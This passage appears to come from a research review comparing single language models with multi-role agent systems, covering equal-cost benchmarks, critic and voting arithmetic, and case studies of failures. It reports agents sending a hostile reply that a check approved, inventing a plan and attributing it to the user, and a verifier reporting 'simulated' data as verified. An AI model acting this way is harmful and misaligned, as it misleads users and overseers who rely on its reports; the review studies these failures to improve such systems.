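In 23 of Gemini's 124 cases, the correct answer appeared somewhere in the sequential workers' reasoning but not in the final answer. The single model made the same kind of mistake in nine of the other 72. The sequential workers also considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single model. This helped when the single model had stopped too early, but otherwise it tended to lead them away from the question.

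### Why notes can't contain more than their source

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect one model to do well. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context available to one model, and M the messages that roles write from C. The mutual information I(Y;C) measures how much C reduces uncertainty about Y. The argument has three steps:

1. The roles write M from C, so M adds nothing about Y for a reader who already has C. In symbols, I(Y;M | C) = 0.
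2. A reader can take in C and M in either order and learn the same total, so I(Y;C) + I(Y;M | C) = I(Y;M) + I(Y;C | M).
3. The second term on the left is zero, and the last term can't be negative. Therefore I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M).

Suppose a user is equally likely to want advice or sympathy, and an early message makes clear which. The full conversation then contains one bit of information about what the user wants. If the notes leave out that message half the time, they contain half a bit on average. Someone who reads the conversation can always tell what the user wants, while someone who reads only the notes can be right at most 75% of the time.

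Tran and Kiela prove the same thing for error rates. A reader with C could write the messages itself and then answer exactly as the last role would, so its lowest possible error rate can't be higher than that role's.

However, this applies to the best possible reader, and real models often miss things in their context. Notes can help by highlighting what matters, as o3-mini's notes did for the stronger o1 in *Social World Models*. The inequality also gives neither design an advantage in principle when the last role receives both the notes and the full context, because I(Y;C,M) then equals I(Y;C).

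That is roughly the situation in the paper's own experiments, where the aggregator always receives the question, the only outside evidence. An ideal reader would do equally well in every design, so the inequality doesn't predict the results in the table. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) similarly proves that messages add no information when every agent has the same evidence. The proof doesn't imply that one model will beat a debate that uses the same amount of reasoning, which only an experiment can settle.

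### What happens when the reasoning is damaged

If real models read their context imperfectly, dividing the work might help most when the context is hard to use. Tran and Kiela tested this with Qwen on MuSiQue, using a budget of 1,000 tokens. They let the model reason, damaged its reasoning text, and had it answer from the damaged version. The table shows accuracy after they replaced some of the reasoning with random tokens, and includes their results for a 100-token budget for comparison.

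| Condition | One model (%) | Sequential (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| 30% replaced | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| 50% replaced | 23.1 | 22.3 |
| 70% replaced | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| No damage, budget of 100 tokens | 20.0 | 22.0 |

The sequential design overtook the single model at 70%. It also did slightly better when the researchers masked 70% of the words, but not when they deleted 70% or added 30 irrelevant sentences.

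The last two rows are almost the same, which suggests a simpler explanation than the researchers' view that a structured process filters out misleading material. Replacing 70% of the reasoning may have made it useless, so both designs performed as they would with almost no reasoning, a condition in which the sequential design was already slightly ahead. The sequential design's workers also write short results after the replacement, and these reach the next step intact.

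The damage was to the model's own reasoning, not to the question, so the test is little evidence of how well a chatbot would follow a long, confusing conversation.

### MetaMind's missing conversation

The inequality matters more for MetaMind, whose responder really does lack some of the evidence. Zhang and colleagues define the reply as the text that maximises

∏ p(next token | tokens so far, chosen hypothesis, social memory, latest message)

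The first draft isn't conditioned on the earlier conversation, which can influence it only through the hypothesis and the memory. The hypothesis describes the user's state of mind, so a detail that matters only for the reply, such as a suggestion the user has already rejected, could easily get lost.

MetaMind can recover such details when it revises a draft, because the revision prompt includes an instruction to refer to the conversation with phrases such as "Last time you mentioned…". But it revises a draft only if the draft fails the final check, and that check gives little weight to the earlier conversation.

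A simple remedy is to give the responder the conversation as well as the hypothesis, as EPO does for its speaker. This needs a longer prompt but no extra calls, and in principle the responder could then do at least as well. A real model might not do better, though, because a short prompt may keep it focused on the hypothesis. MAGneT's final writer has the same gap, so testing this change would be useful for both systems.

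### Other comparisons at equal cost

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed nine studies, including Tran and Kiela's, and grouped their comparisons by what the single model could do. On average, multi-agent systems scored 3.2 points lower than a single model that gave one answer, 5.1 lower than one that could sample several, and 1.2 lower than one with a matched limit on some resource. The groups contain different comparisons, so the three averages don't form a trend. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the sample is unrepresentative.

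Comparisons within a study are more informative. In 123 cases, a multi-agent system beat a single answer from the same model, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared when the single model could sample several answers. In one of the nine studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five copies 71.5%. A majority vote on the answers the copies gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate itself did not improve accuracy.

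The *PACE* experiment with Llama-3.1-8B had a similar result. Five copies of the model debated difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds, using about 19,600 tokens and scoring 56.7%. A vote among 16 independent answers scored 58.1% with about 14,000 tokens. The difference in scores is well within the margin of error, so debate was no better even though it used more tokens.

Another part of the experiment tested debate when no role has all the evidence. Each of five copies received four facts favouring the wrong option and two of the six facts favouring the right one. Together they had enough to answer, but after debating they were right only 18% of the time, worse than guessing among the four options. One copy with all the facts scored 92.5% in a single call. Every copy mentioned all of its private facts in only 6% of cases. This was a small model on an artificial task, but it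 shows that debate can perform very poorly when the right reply depends on roles passing on everything relevant.

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) tested the familiar combination of a planner, an executor and a critic, all running on one unchanged 7-billion-parameter model. An automatic search improved their prompts, using as many model calls in total as a search for the best single-agent prompt.

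On 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%. The team gained only 1.5 points even though it used more computation during the test, with 32 calls per task compared with the single agent's 18. With so few tasks, the team's real advantage could still be several points. However, the search left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, which suggests that it found nothing useful to add to them. On a shopping task, the team scored 0.185 and the single agent 0.245, though that difference could also be due to chance.

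### How the task and the model change the result

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found much larger effects in both directions. They tested nine models on six kinds of work, comparing a single agent with four multi-agent designs under the same tools, prompts and computation limits. The average effect of using several agents was a relative change of −0.3%, but the effect varied greatly by task.

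In financial analysis, a coordinator with several workers raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. One worker could examine the news while another read company filings and a third considered the effects on operations. In a Minecraft planning task, the single agent scored 56.8%, while the multi-agent designs all scored between 17.0% and 34.6%. Making an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, such as looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting, so assigning the steps to different agents mostly added messages.

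Replying in conversation seems closer to the planning task. The approach depends on a guess about the person's state, and the wording depends on the approach, so these jobs can't run in parallel. A difficult medical case might be more like the financial task, since separate roles could look into different explanations. Both comparisons are only analogies, because the study included no social tasks.

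Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This is plausible, because a strong agent leaves fewer mistakes to correct, but 45% isn't a reliable cut-off. One multi-agent design raised the score on office tasks from 62.9% to 66.4%, although the starting score was already well above 45%. On terminal tasks, the single agent scored only 34.4%, yet adding a coordinator lowered the score to 27.8%.

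The statistical support is also weaker than it first appears. The claim depends on an interaction in the researchers' model, which measures whether the effect of adding agents shrinks as the single agent gets better. This interaction was no longer statistically significant when they accounted for having only six benchmarks. They still found that all the systems do well on tasks where a single agent does well, but that is a different and less surprising claim.

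The budgets also may not have been equal. The paper reports that all the systems had the same total of reasoning tokens, but that the most complex design achieved only a fifth as many successes per thousand tokens as the single agent, at a similar success rate. Both can be true only if the second figure includes tokens that the first leaves out. The multi-agent designs probably used more tokens overall, which makes their failures stronger evidence against them and their gains harder to interpret.

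Tran and Kiela found a less dramatic pattern across Gemini versions. With no limit on thinking, Gemini 2 Flash scored 34.7% on MuSiQue as a single model and 30.8% with the sequential design. With the newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the scores were 49.1% and 48.9%. Better models may therefore lose less when they coordinate, but the sequential design still only about matched the single model. The counselling results are consistent with this, since MAGneT's roles helped an 8B model but a single 70B model did better.

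### Several specialisations in one pass

If different perspectives help but messages between roles are inefficient, one model may be able to combine the perspectives. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe such a method, Mixture of Roles, in *One Model, Many Minds*.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Adding another list, called a steering vector, to the hidden state changes how the model continues the text. To make a steering vector for a skeptic, the researchers take the average difference between the hidden states when the prompt describes a skeptic and when it doesn't. They start with seven roles: mathematician, software engineer, data scientist, logician, teacher, skeptic and doctor.

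A small network called a router then receives the question and gives a weight w to each of the most relevant vectors e. Their weighted sum v changes the hidden state h:

v = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

new h = h + α · (length of h / length of v) · v

α sets the size of the change relative to h. The system applies the change once, halfway through the model's layers and at the last token of the question, and the model then answers in a single call. Training adjusts the vectors and the router but leaves the backbone model unchanged. For medical questions, the trained router mostly used the vectors that started as the teacher, skeptic and doctor.

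The table gives the average accuracy on five tests of knowledge, mathematics and medicine.

| System | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 65.9 | 69.7 |
| Role described in the prompt, average of seven | 66.6 | 69.8 |
| Debate | 68.6 | 71.6 |
| AgentVerse, a multi-role system | 69.3 | 72.4 |
| Mixture of Roles | 69.3 | 71.5 |

Mixture of Roles roughly matched the best multi-role systems while using about a twentieth as many tokens. Describing a role in the prompt barely helped, which supports Gürcan and Challenger's view that a role's label has little effect by itself.

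But the method had an advantage because it was trained, while the plain model and the multi-role systems weren't. On Llama, another baseline, with a trained prompt but no roles, scored 68.0, so training alone might explain over half of the improvement. On Qwen, the trained prompt didn't help. The results also don't include a plain model that votes among twenty answers, which would use about as many tokens as the multi-role systems.

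Zeng and colleagues ran one test related to social behaviour, in which models answered open questions while showing more or less of traits such as agreeableness. Another model rated how well the trait came across. Mixture of Roles scored 9.8 out of 10 with Llama, compared with 8.3 for a role description in the prompt. The test had no multi-role baseline, and showing agreeableness on demand is different from recognising when a person needs it.

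The method also combines styles of thinking rather than steps. It produces no written hypothesis for a person to inspect and no draft for a critic to reject, so it could replace the four parallel workers in Tran and Kiela's design more easily than it could replace a check like g-AMIE's.

### From factual questions to conversation

No published test seems to give one model and a multi-role system the same token budget on a social task, though several studies come close. SOTOPIA-TOM equalised the tokens for two kinds of notes, but both versions took notes, so it tested what the notes contained rather than the effect of dividing the work. Wang, Chong and colleagues found almost no benefit when an untrained Qwen model planned and replied in separate calls on SOTOPIA, but they didn't equalise the tokens.

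*MASCOT* (2026) compares a companion system with several personas to other methods on emotional-support conversations, including self-consistency, which samples several answers from one model. Self-consistency is a good baseline, but it equalises computation only if the number of samples is set to match the computation the personas use.

The theoretical argument also applies to conversation, even when there is no single right answer. A responder with the whole conversation could write the notes itself and then reply as the other responder would, so its best possible reply is at least as good by any standard. The experimental results are less certain to apply, for reasons that point in different directions.

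On factual questions, the single model outperforms several roles by making good use of its reasoning budget. In Tran and Kiela's tests, increasing that budget from 100 to 1,000 tokens raised its accuracy by almost 13 points. Longer reasoning seems to help less on social tasks. Gong and colleagues found that it barely changed scores on ToMBench, and that reasoning before replying slightly lowered Qwen's goal scores on SOTOPIA. A single model may therefore gain less from a large budget in conversation, which would make it easier for separate roles to improve on its replies.

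Sampling is also harder to use in conversation, because a program can count votes for "1995", but two good replies to a grieving person will rarely have the same wording. For open-ended text, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a comparison in which one model writes several independent drafts and a final call selects or combines them. This would suit conversation well, though the final call could favour bland drafts or drafts that a judge model would score highly.

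Losing information between roles can even help in a conversation. A role that never receives a user's secret can't reveal it, and a critic that receives only the draft can't be influenced by the reasoning behind it. A test that scores only factual accuracy doesn't measure either benefit. Some of what matters in a conversation also isn't in the context. If a user hasn't said whether they want advice, neither longer reasoning nor another role can find out for certain, so the better system asks the user.

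A fair test would also have to count the text that each call reads. Thinking-token budgets exclude this input, but it can account for most of the cost in a long conversation. If ten roles each read a 3,000-token conversation, they process 30,000 input tokens, compared with 3,000 for a single model that reads it once. A developer could spend the difference on several more drafts or a better model.

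## Roles that conflict and checks that approve mistakes

Even with equal computation, dividing a reply among roles creates a risk that one role will pass a mistake to the next and a check will approve it before the user sees the reply. Zhang and colleagues present two conversations in which this happened in MetaMind, along with the hypotheses, rules, drafts and scores behind each reply.

### A hostile reply that scored 0.93

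In one conversation, MetaMind plays an analyst who is competing with the user for a promotion. The two have already insulted each other's work. The user then says that their own idea succeeded, unlike MetaMind's "untested code", and that they hope MetaMind has fixed the bugs before the next day's pitch.

The inference role wrote one hypothesis, that the user wanted MetaMind to doubt itself. The norm role then wrote rules to project supreme confidence, cast doubt on the user's figures and "preserve aggressive posture", rather than setting professional limits. The first draft accused the user of relying on outdated data, and the check rejected it with a score of 0.84. In the next round, the norm role called for a "final sting", and the responder told the user to polish their excuses. The check scored this reply 0.93, and MetaMind sent it.

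Zhang and colleagues blame this partly on the inference role, whose output missed that someone who wants to lead a team would do better to stay calm. The norm role also made things worse. The scenario describes two rivals who undermine each other, and the role seems to have treated this behaviour as the norm. It generated its own rules each round, and no other role reviewed them. If a developer had written a rule in advance against insulting colleagues, the check could have compared the reply with it.

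The score is also odd. Empathy makes up 80% of it, so a total of 0.93 requires an empathy score of at least 0.91, even with full marks for everything else. Part of the empathy score is for matching the user's emotion, which an angry reply to an angry message does. But most of it is for taking the user's perspective, which this reply clearly doesn't do.

### A plan that nobody proposed

In the other conversation, MetaMind plays Jamie, who shares a flat with the user, Alex. Alex says their lease is coming up for renewal and asks whether Jamie wants to stay another year. The scenario includes occasional disagreements about household responsibilities but no details about them.

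| Round | Draft reply | Score | New note about Alex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jamie likes living together, mentions problems with dishes and noise, and asks about Alex's concerns | 0.86 | Appreciates open dialogue |
| 2 | Jamie agrees that they should sort out the issues first, and proposes a chore schedule, quiet hours and a trial of a few weeks | 0.88 | Values proactive problem-solving |
| 3 | Jamie calls this a great plan and is glad that they agree | 0.93 | |

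Alex received only the third draft, so to Alex, Jamie seems to answer a question about the lease by agreeing to a plan nobody has proposed.

Zhang and colleagues blame the memory, which recorded that Alex appreciates open dialogue when Alex had only asked a question. But the stored notes don't mention chores or quiet hours. Those details probably came from the rejected drafts, which the system seems to have treated as messages it had already sent. By the third round, it attributed its own proposal for a trial period to Alex, citing as evidence that Alex "suggests trying for a few weeks".

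The same thing seems to have happened in the conversation between the analysts. In the second round, the inference role concluded that the user felt cornered because MetaMind had pointed out their outdated data, but that criticism appeared only in the draft MetaMind withheld. A simple remedy would be to delete rejected drafts or label them as unsent.

### Why the check missed both mistakes

MetaMind checks whether a reply fits the system's beliefs about the user, but not whether those beliefs are true. Direct agreement with the chosen hypothesis adds little to the score, but the check also judges empathy, partly using the user's inferred state and the stored notes. If the hypothesis is that Alex wants a trial period, a reply that warmly agrees to one looks empathetic. The conversation could reveal the mistake, because Alex never mentioned a trial, but the conversation counts too little in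 the score to offset a high empathy rating.

In two of the successful conversations that Zhang and colleagues print, the final replies scored 0.92 and 0.93, about the same as the two failures. The check also rejected Jamie's first draft, which Zhang and colleagues consider good apart from the invented details, and approved the draft that made least sense to Alex.

### How much a critic can help

A critic's value depends on how often it catches bad drafts and how often it rejects good ones. Suppose that 20% of drafts are bad and that the critic wrongly rejects 10% of good drafts. The responder rewrites each rejected draft once, nobody checks the new version, and 20% of the new versions are also bad. The table shows the results for 100 drafts with a critic that catches 60% of bad drafts and with one that catches only 20%, perhaps because it tends to miss the same mistakes as the responder.

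| | Critic catches 60% | Critic catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts approved | 8 | 16 |
| Bad drafts rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Good drafts rejected | 8 | 8 |
| Bad replies among the rewrites | 4 | 2.4 |
| Bad replies in total | 12 | 18.4 |

The better critic removes 40% of the bad replies, and the weaker one removes only 8%. If b is the share of drafts that are bad, c is the share of bad drafts the critic catches and f is the share of good drafts it rejects, the final share of bad replies is

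b · [1 − (1 − b)(c − f)]

A critic's benefit depends on how much more often it rejects bad drafts than good ones. A critic that rejects 60% of both doesn't improve the replies.

These rates are invented, but the higher catch rate is realistic for a narrow check. Cicero's check on intent caught 65% of the messages it was meant to catch. A critic would probably do worse at judging whether a guess about someone's feelings is right.

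Running the same critic again doesn't help much, because the mistakes that remain are ones it tends to miss. If the critic checks every new version until it approves one, the share of bad replies falls only from 12% to 10% with the better critic, and from 18.4% to 18.2% with the weaker one.

The example also assumes that each rewrite starts afresh, which MetaMind's rewrites didn't. If half of the rewrites of bad drafts are also bad, the final share of bad replies rises to 15.6% with the better critic and 19.6% with the weaker one. Without any check it would be 20%, so the weaker critic barely helps.

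### When roles share a blind spot

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), uses the term "monoculture collapse" for failures that several roles share because they run on the same or similar models. In an invented example, five fraud checks use variants of one model and all miss the same new scheme. The system then reports high confidence because the checks agree. Reid and colleagues don't measure how often this happens.

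Wu and Markchom's results fit this concern, since their critic shared a backbone model with the role it criticised and barely changed the system's accuracy. But a critic can have little effect for other reasons, such as a poor prompt.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted false facts into the information given to roles. They used questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and ran three Qwen models in six multi-role designs, including a chain, a vote and a debate. A false fact in the roles' shared input lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one role received it.

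This suggests that roles can correct or outvote another role's mistake if they have the correct information. But the experiment didn't test blind spots directly, because the false facts came from the input, not from the model's own beliefs. The largest model, with 122 billion parameters, was the most accurate in every design before the researchers added errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the roles shared a false fact.

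Yu and colleagues also include a single-call baseline called "internal roles". In one prompt, they instruct the model to break down the question, propose claims, verify them and combine the results privately, then give only the answer and a short note. This is a useful control because it keeps the steps without the separate calls. However, they didn't give the single call the same number of tokens as the divided systems, so the comparison can't isolate how much the separate calls contribute to spreading or correcting errors.

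### Reporting a mistake or repeating it

Studies can also overstate how far errors spread. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdraws a claim from an earlier version of the study that letting roles read each other's messages raised the rate of false statements from 49.2% to 65.8%. In the experiments, a planner, a booking role and an advisor prepare a trip together, and the booking role's instructions name the wrong destination.

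The judge model may have counted any mention of a wrong fact as an error, even when a role mentioned it only to point out a conflict. For example, a planner might warn that the booking role has Lisbon down as the destination when the trip is to Barcelona. Rodrigues had three other models label the outputs of a later set of runs, separating facts that a role stated as its own from those it attributed to someone else. The original judge had found that the error rate had risen by 26.5 percentage points in these runs, but the rate of errors that roles stated as their own changed by −2.1 points, which isn't distinguishable from zero.

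In runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, planners and advisors that had read the booking role's messages wrote 50 messages. Of these, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source, one gave the right destination and none adopted the wrong one. With a Llama model, two of 40 messages adopted the wrong destination. People have not yet checked the labels. Some later analyses found a small increase in adopted errors.

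This is encouraging for role division, but the roles had the advantage of instructions to flag discrepancies and a task that included the right destination. MetaMind's responder had no reliable second source when it wrote Jamie's reply. The accuracy results from Yu and colleagues don't have the same measurement problem, because their judge ignores wrong answers that a role mentions only to reject.

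### Ways to settle a disagreement

When roles disagree, the system needs a rule for deciding what reaches the user. In the simplest design, the role that writes last decides. EPO's speaker, for example, may ignore the planner's strategy. If it does, a developer who reads a sensible plan in the log may wrongly assume that the reply followed it.

The last writer can also misunderstand another role even when the two don't openly disagree. In an example from Reid and colleagues, one role reports that a damaged electrical substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. A second role, which writes public announcements, takes this to mean the problem is solved and tells residents to use power normally. The extra demand causes another blackout.

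A critic with veto power can block a draft, which protects users only if the critic is right. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 multi-role systems, including one with a planner, an executor and a replanner that decides whether to continue. In several runs, the executor found the right answer, but the replanner kept rejecting it until time ran out. The user would have had no way of knowing this. In a conversation, a mistaken veto might instead lead to a vague reply that looks like sensible caution, as could happen with g-AMIE's check.

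Merging combines several outputs into one, as the Director in Cho's system does. This can hide a serious disagreement. Suppose one role suggests asking whether a user is thinking about suicide, and another suggests not putting pressure on them. A merged reply might say "I'm here if you ever want to talk", which sounds kind but leaves out the question and any sign that one role had flagged a possible emergency.

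A vote works best when the voters make different mistakes. The next table extends the earlier example to three critics whose mistakes are independent. As before, each rejects 10% of good drafts.

| Rule for rejecting a draft | Bad replies if each critic catches 60% | Bad replies if each critic catches 20% | Good drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic decides | 12.0% | 18.4% | 10% |
| Two of three must object | 10.1% | 18.8% | 3% |
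| Any one of three can object | 9.4% | 16.5% | 27% |

A majority vote helps good critics but makes weak ones slightly worse, because two weak critics rarely catch the same bad draft. Letting any one critic reject a draft catches more mistakes but also rejects over a quarter of the good drafts. If the three critics share all their blind spots, they always vote the same way and give the same result as one critic. Their agreement could then make a mistaken approval look especially reliable.

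Reid and colleagues add that critics who see each other's votes may go along with them, so votes should at least be secret. But voting can't supply information that none of the roles has. If the roles disagree about whether the user wants advice or sympathy, the system can ask the user, as SToM does when its confidence is low.

### Emotion against social rules

Roles and components can also conflict even when each works as intended. In *Sentipolis*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 25 simulated characters emotions that last from one conversation to the next, so a character who has just argued stays annoyed for a while. Three numbers between −1 and 1 represent how pleasant, energised and in control the character feels, and each number halves every two simulated hours.

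The system uses data on people's emotions to turn the numbers into a label, then writes a description of the feeling into the prompt. It also stores an emotion with each memory.

Fu and colleagues removed four components in turn. The table shows how the scores changed, with Kimi-K2 playing the characters and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. Social rules are scored from −10 to 0 and the other measures from 0 to 10. A positive number means the score rose without the component.

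| Component removed | Social rules | Empathy | Emotional continuity | Believability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of emotion on memories and replies | +1.50 | +0.50 | −1.72 | −0.11 |
| Fading of emotions over time | +0.11 | +0.28 | +0.11 | −1.22 |
| Description of the emotion in words | +1.94 | +0.44 | −1.94 | +0.67 |
| Matching with data on people's emotions | +0.65 | +0.35 | +0.29 | −1.41 |

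Every component lowered the social-rules score, and the two that did most to keep a character's emotions consistent lowered it most. This is plausible, because a character who remembers an insult and receives a vivid description of its own anger is more likely to be rude.

Fu and colleagues see the lower scores as a sign of realism, since people also break minor social rules when they are upset. That is reasonable for a simulated town, but a support chatbot shouldn't become impatient because an earlier conversation went badly. If a developer added a norm check to this system, the check would have to keep correcting a tendency that another component introduced, and a single overall score would hide this conflict.

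More surprisingly, Grok-4's empathy scores fell slightly compared with a version of Park and colleagues' *Generative Agents*, while those of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 rose by more than a fifth. Fu and colleagues suggest that Grok-4 focused so much on its own emotional state that it responded less to its partner's.

All the differences in the ablation are multiples of 1/18 or 1/17, which suggests that each average covers only about 18 ratings. Kimi-K2 also broke social rules more than any of the other five models in the study, several of which scored close to zero, so the effect would probably be smaller with them. Human raters couldn't confirm the judge's social-rules scores because the conversations they read contained almost no violations.

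### Silent failures and unused evidence

Ma and colleagues found that 75% of the failures in their tests were silent, meaning the system returned a plausible answer that was incomplete or wrong. Crashes and timeouts together accounted for only about 8%. The researchers needed correct answers for comparison, but conversations usually have no answer key, so silent failures would be even harder to detect there.

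In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for where such errors could have been stopped. They had Claude read the full logs of 95 failed runs, mostly on research questions and programming, from six multi-role systems. For each run, Claude recorded where the error began, whether anything in the log contradicted it, and how the roles reacted.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed. The roles acted on it in only seven of these runs. In 41, they never mentioned it, and in 19, a role acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

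These figures suggest that many failures happened even though the system had the information to prevent them. They don't show how often roles overlook evidence in general, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs. When a role notices and corrects an error, the run is more likely to succeed and therefore be excluded from the sample.

A role or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief. The system usually made a new plan based on the same belief, and the problem returned in another form. MetaMind's rewrites of Jamie's reply failed in the same way, as each draft was more specific than the last about a problem Alex had never raised.

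A check also approved a mistake in 44 of the runs. The original errors were 16 poor decisions, 16 invented facts or results, six faulty handoffs between roles, four misread observations and two defective task descriptions. A critic would need different evidence to catch each kind, such as the source for an invented fact or the user's original request for a faulty handoff.

Wang and colleagues judge that an independent critic with access to the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the errors, but they didn't rerun the systems with one. They also suggest storing only claims that have a source. That rule might have helped MetaMind, because Alex had said nothing to support the note about open dialogue.

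### Whether written steps make errors traceable

A defender of role division can fairly reply that a single model makes mistakes too, and that separate roles at least leave a written record. Without the record of each round, nobody could tell why Jamie agreed to quiet hours. Rodrigues could correct the later results because those runs had saved every message. The runs behind the original claim had saved only the judge's summaries, so they can't be rescored.

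Yu and colleagues tested whether a program can use such records to find a faulty role. They disabled one role, so that it returned only a placeholder, and compared the run with a normal run on the same question. Their method estimates how much of each role's decline comes from the roles that supply its input:

unexplained decline = own decline − sum of (weight × decline of each supplying role)

Suppose a planner and the responder that uses its plan both decline by 1, and earlier tests put the weight between them at 0.9. No other role feeds into the planner, so its unexplained decline is 1. The responder's is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the method correctly identifies the planner as the source. Comparing only the two declines would produce a tie.

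The method found the faulty role in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for choosing the role with the largest change. In a related experiment, disabling roles lowered accuracy to about 17%, and restoring the one role the method selected raised it to about 31%, close to the intact system's 32%. But a role that returns a placeholder is much easier to identify than one that writes a plausible but mistaken hypothesis. The method also needs a normal run for comparison, which a developer investigating a user's complaint wouldn't have.

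Reading the logs isn't always enough to find where an error began. In 88 of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, human annotators had marked the decisive mistake. Claude placed the start of the error earlier in 37 runs, at the same step in 40 and later in 11. The differences may arise partly because the annotators were looking for the step whose correction would have saved the run, rather than the step where the error began. The comparison also depends on Claude's judgement, although the researchers checked the 11 later cases by hand.

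Stronger evidence comes from a text search of the logs. In 25 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating role, and the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no role had written. The annotators had blamed a different role in 21 of these 25 runs, most often the one that browsed the web. Those roles may still have made real mistakes, but fixing only them would not have prevented the crash.

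Repeating a failed run may not help a developer find the cause. Ma and colleagues found that repeated runs usually used the same connections between roles (an average overlap of 0.86 out of 1), but the order of the calls was less consistent (0.65). Judge models also disagreed about what had gone wrong. When one system replied that it couldn't answer a question with the tools it had, one judge labelled the reply an empty answer and another labelled it a factual error.

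The record also doesn't require separate roles. A single call can write a hypothesis, a plan and a check before the reply, and a program can save these and show the user only the reply. The "internal roles" baseline lacks a record only because its prompt keeps those steps private.

Separate roles do make it easier to find the cause of a mistake. A developer knows exactly what text each role received, so they can correct a hypothesis and rerun only the later steps. If the reply doesn't change, the hypothesis probably wasn't the cause. This is harder with one continuous answer, although a developer can also edit the answer partway through and let the model continue.

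Neither kind of record helps the user during the conversation unless the system shares some of it. MetaMind could have asked Alex, "Would you want to try a few changes before deciding?" Alex could then have corrected the guess before Jamie treated it as an agreement.
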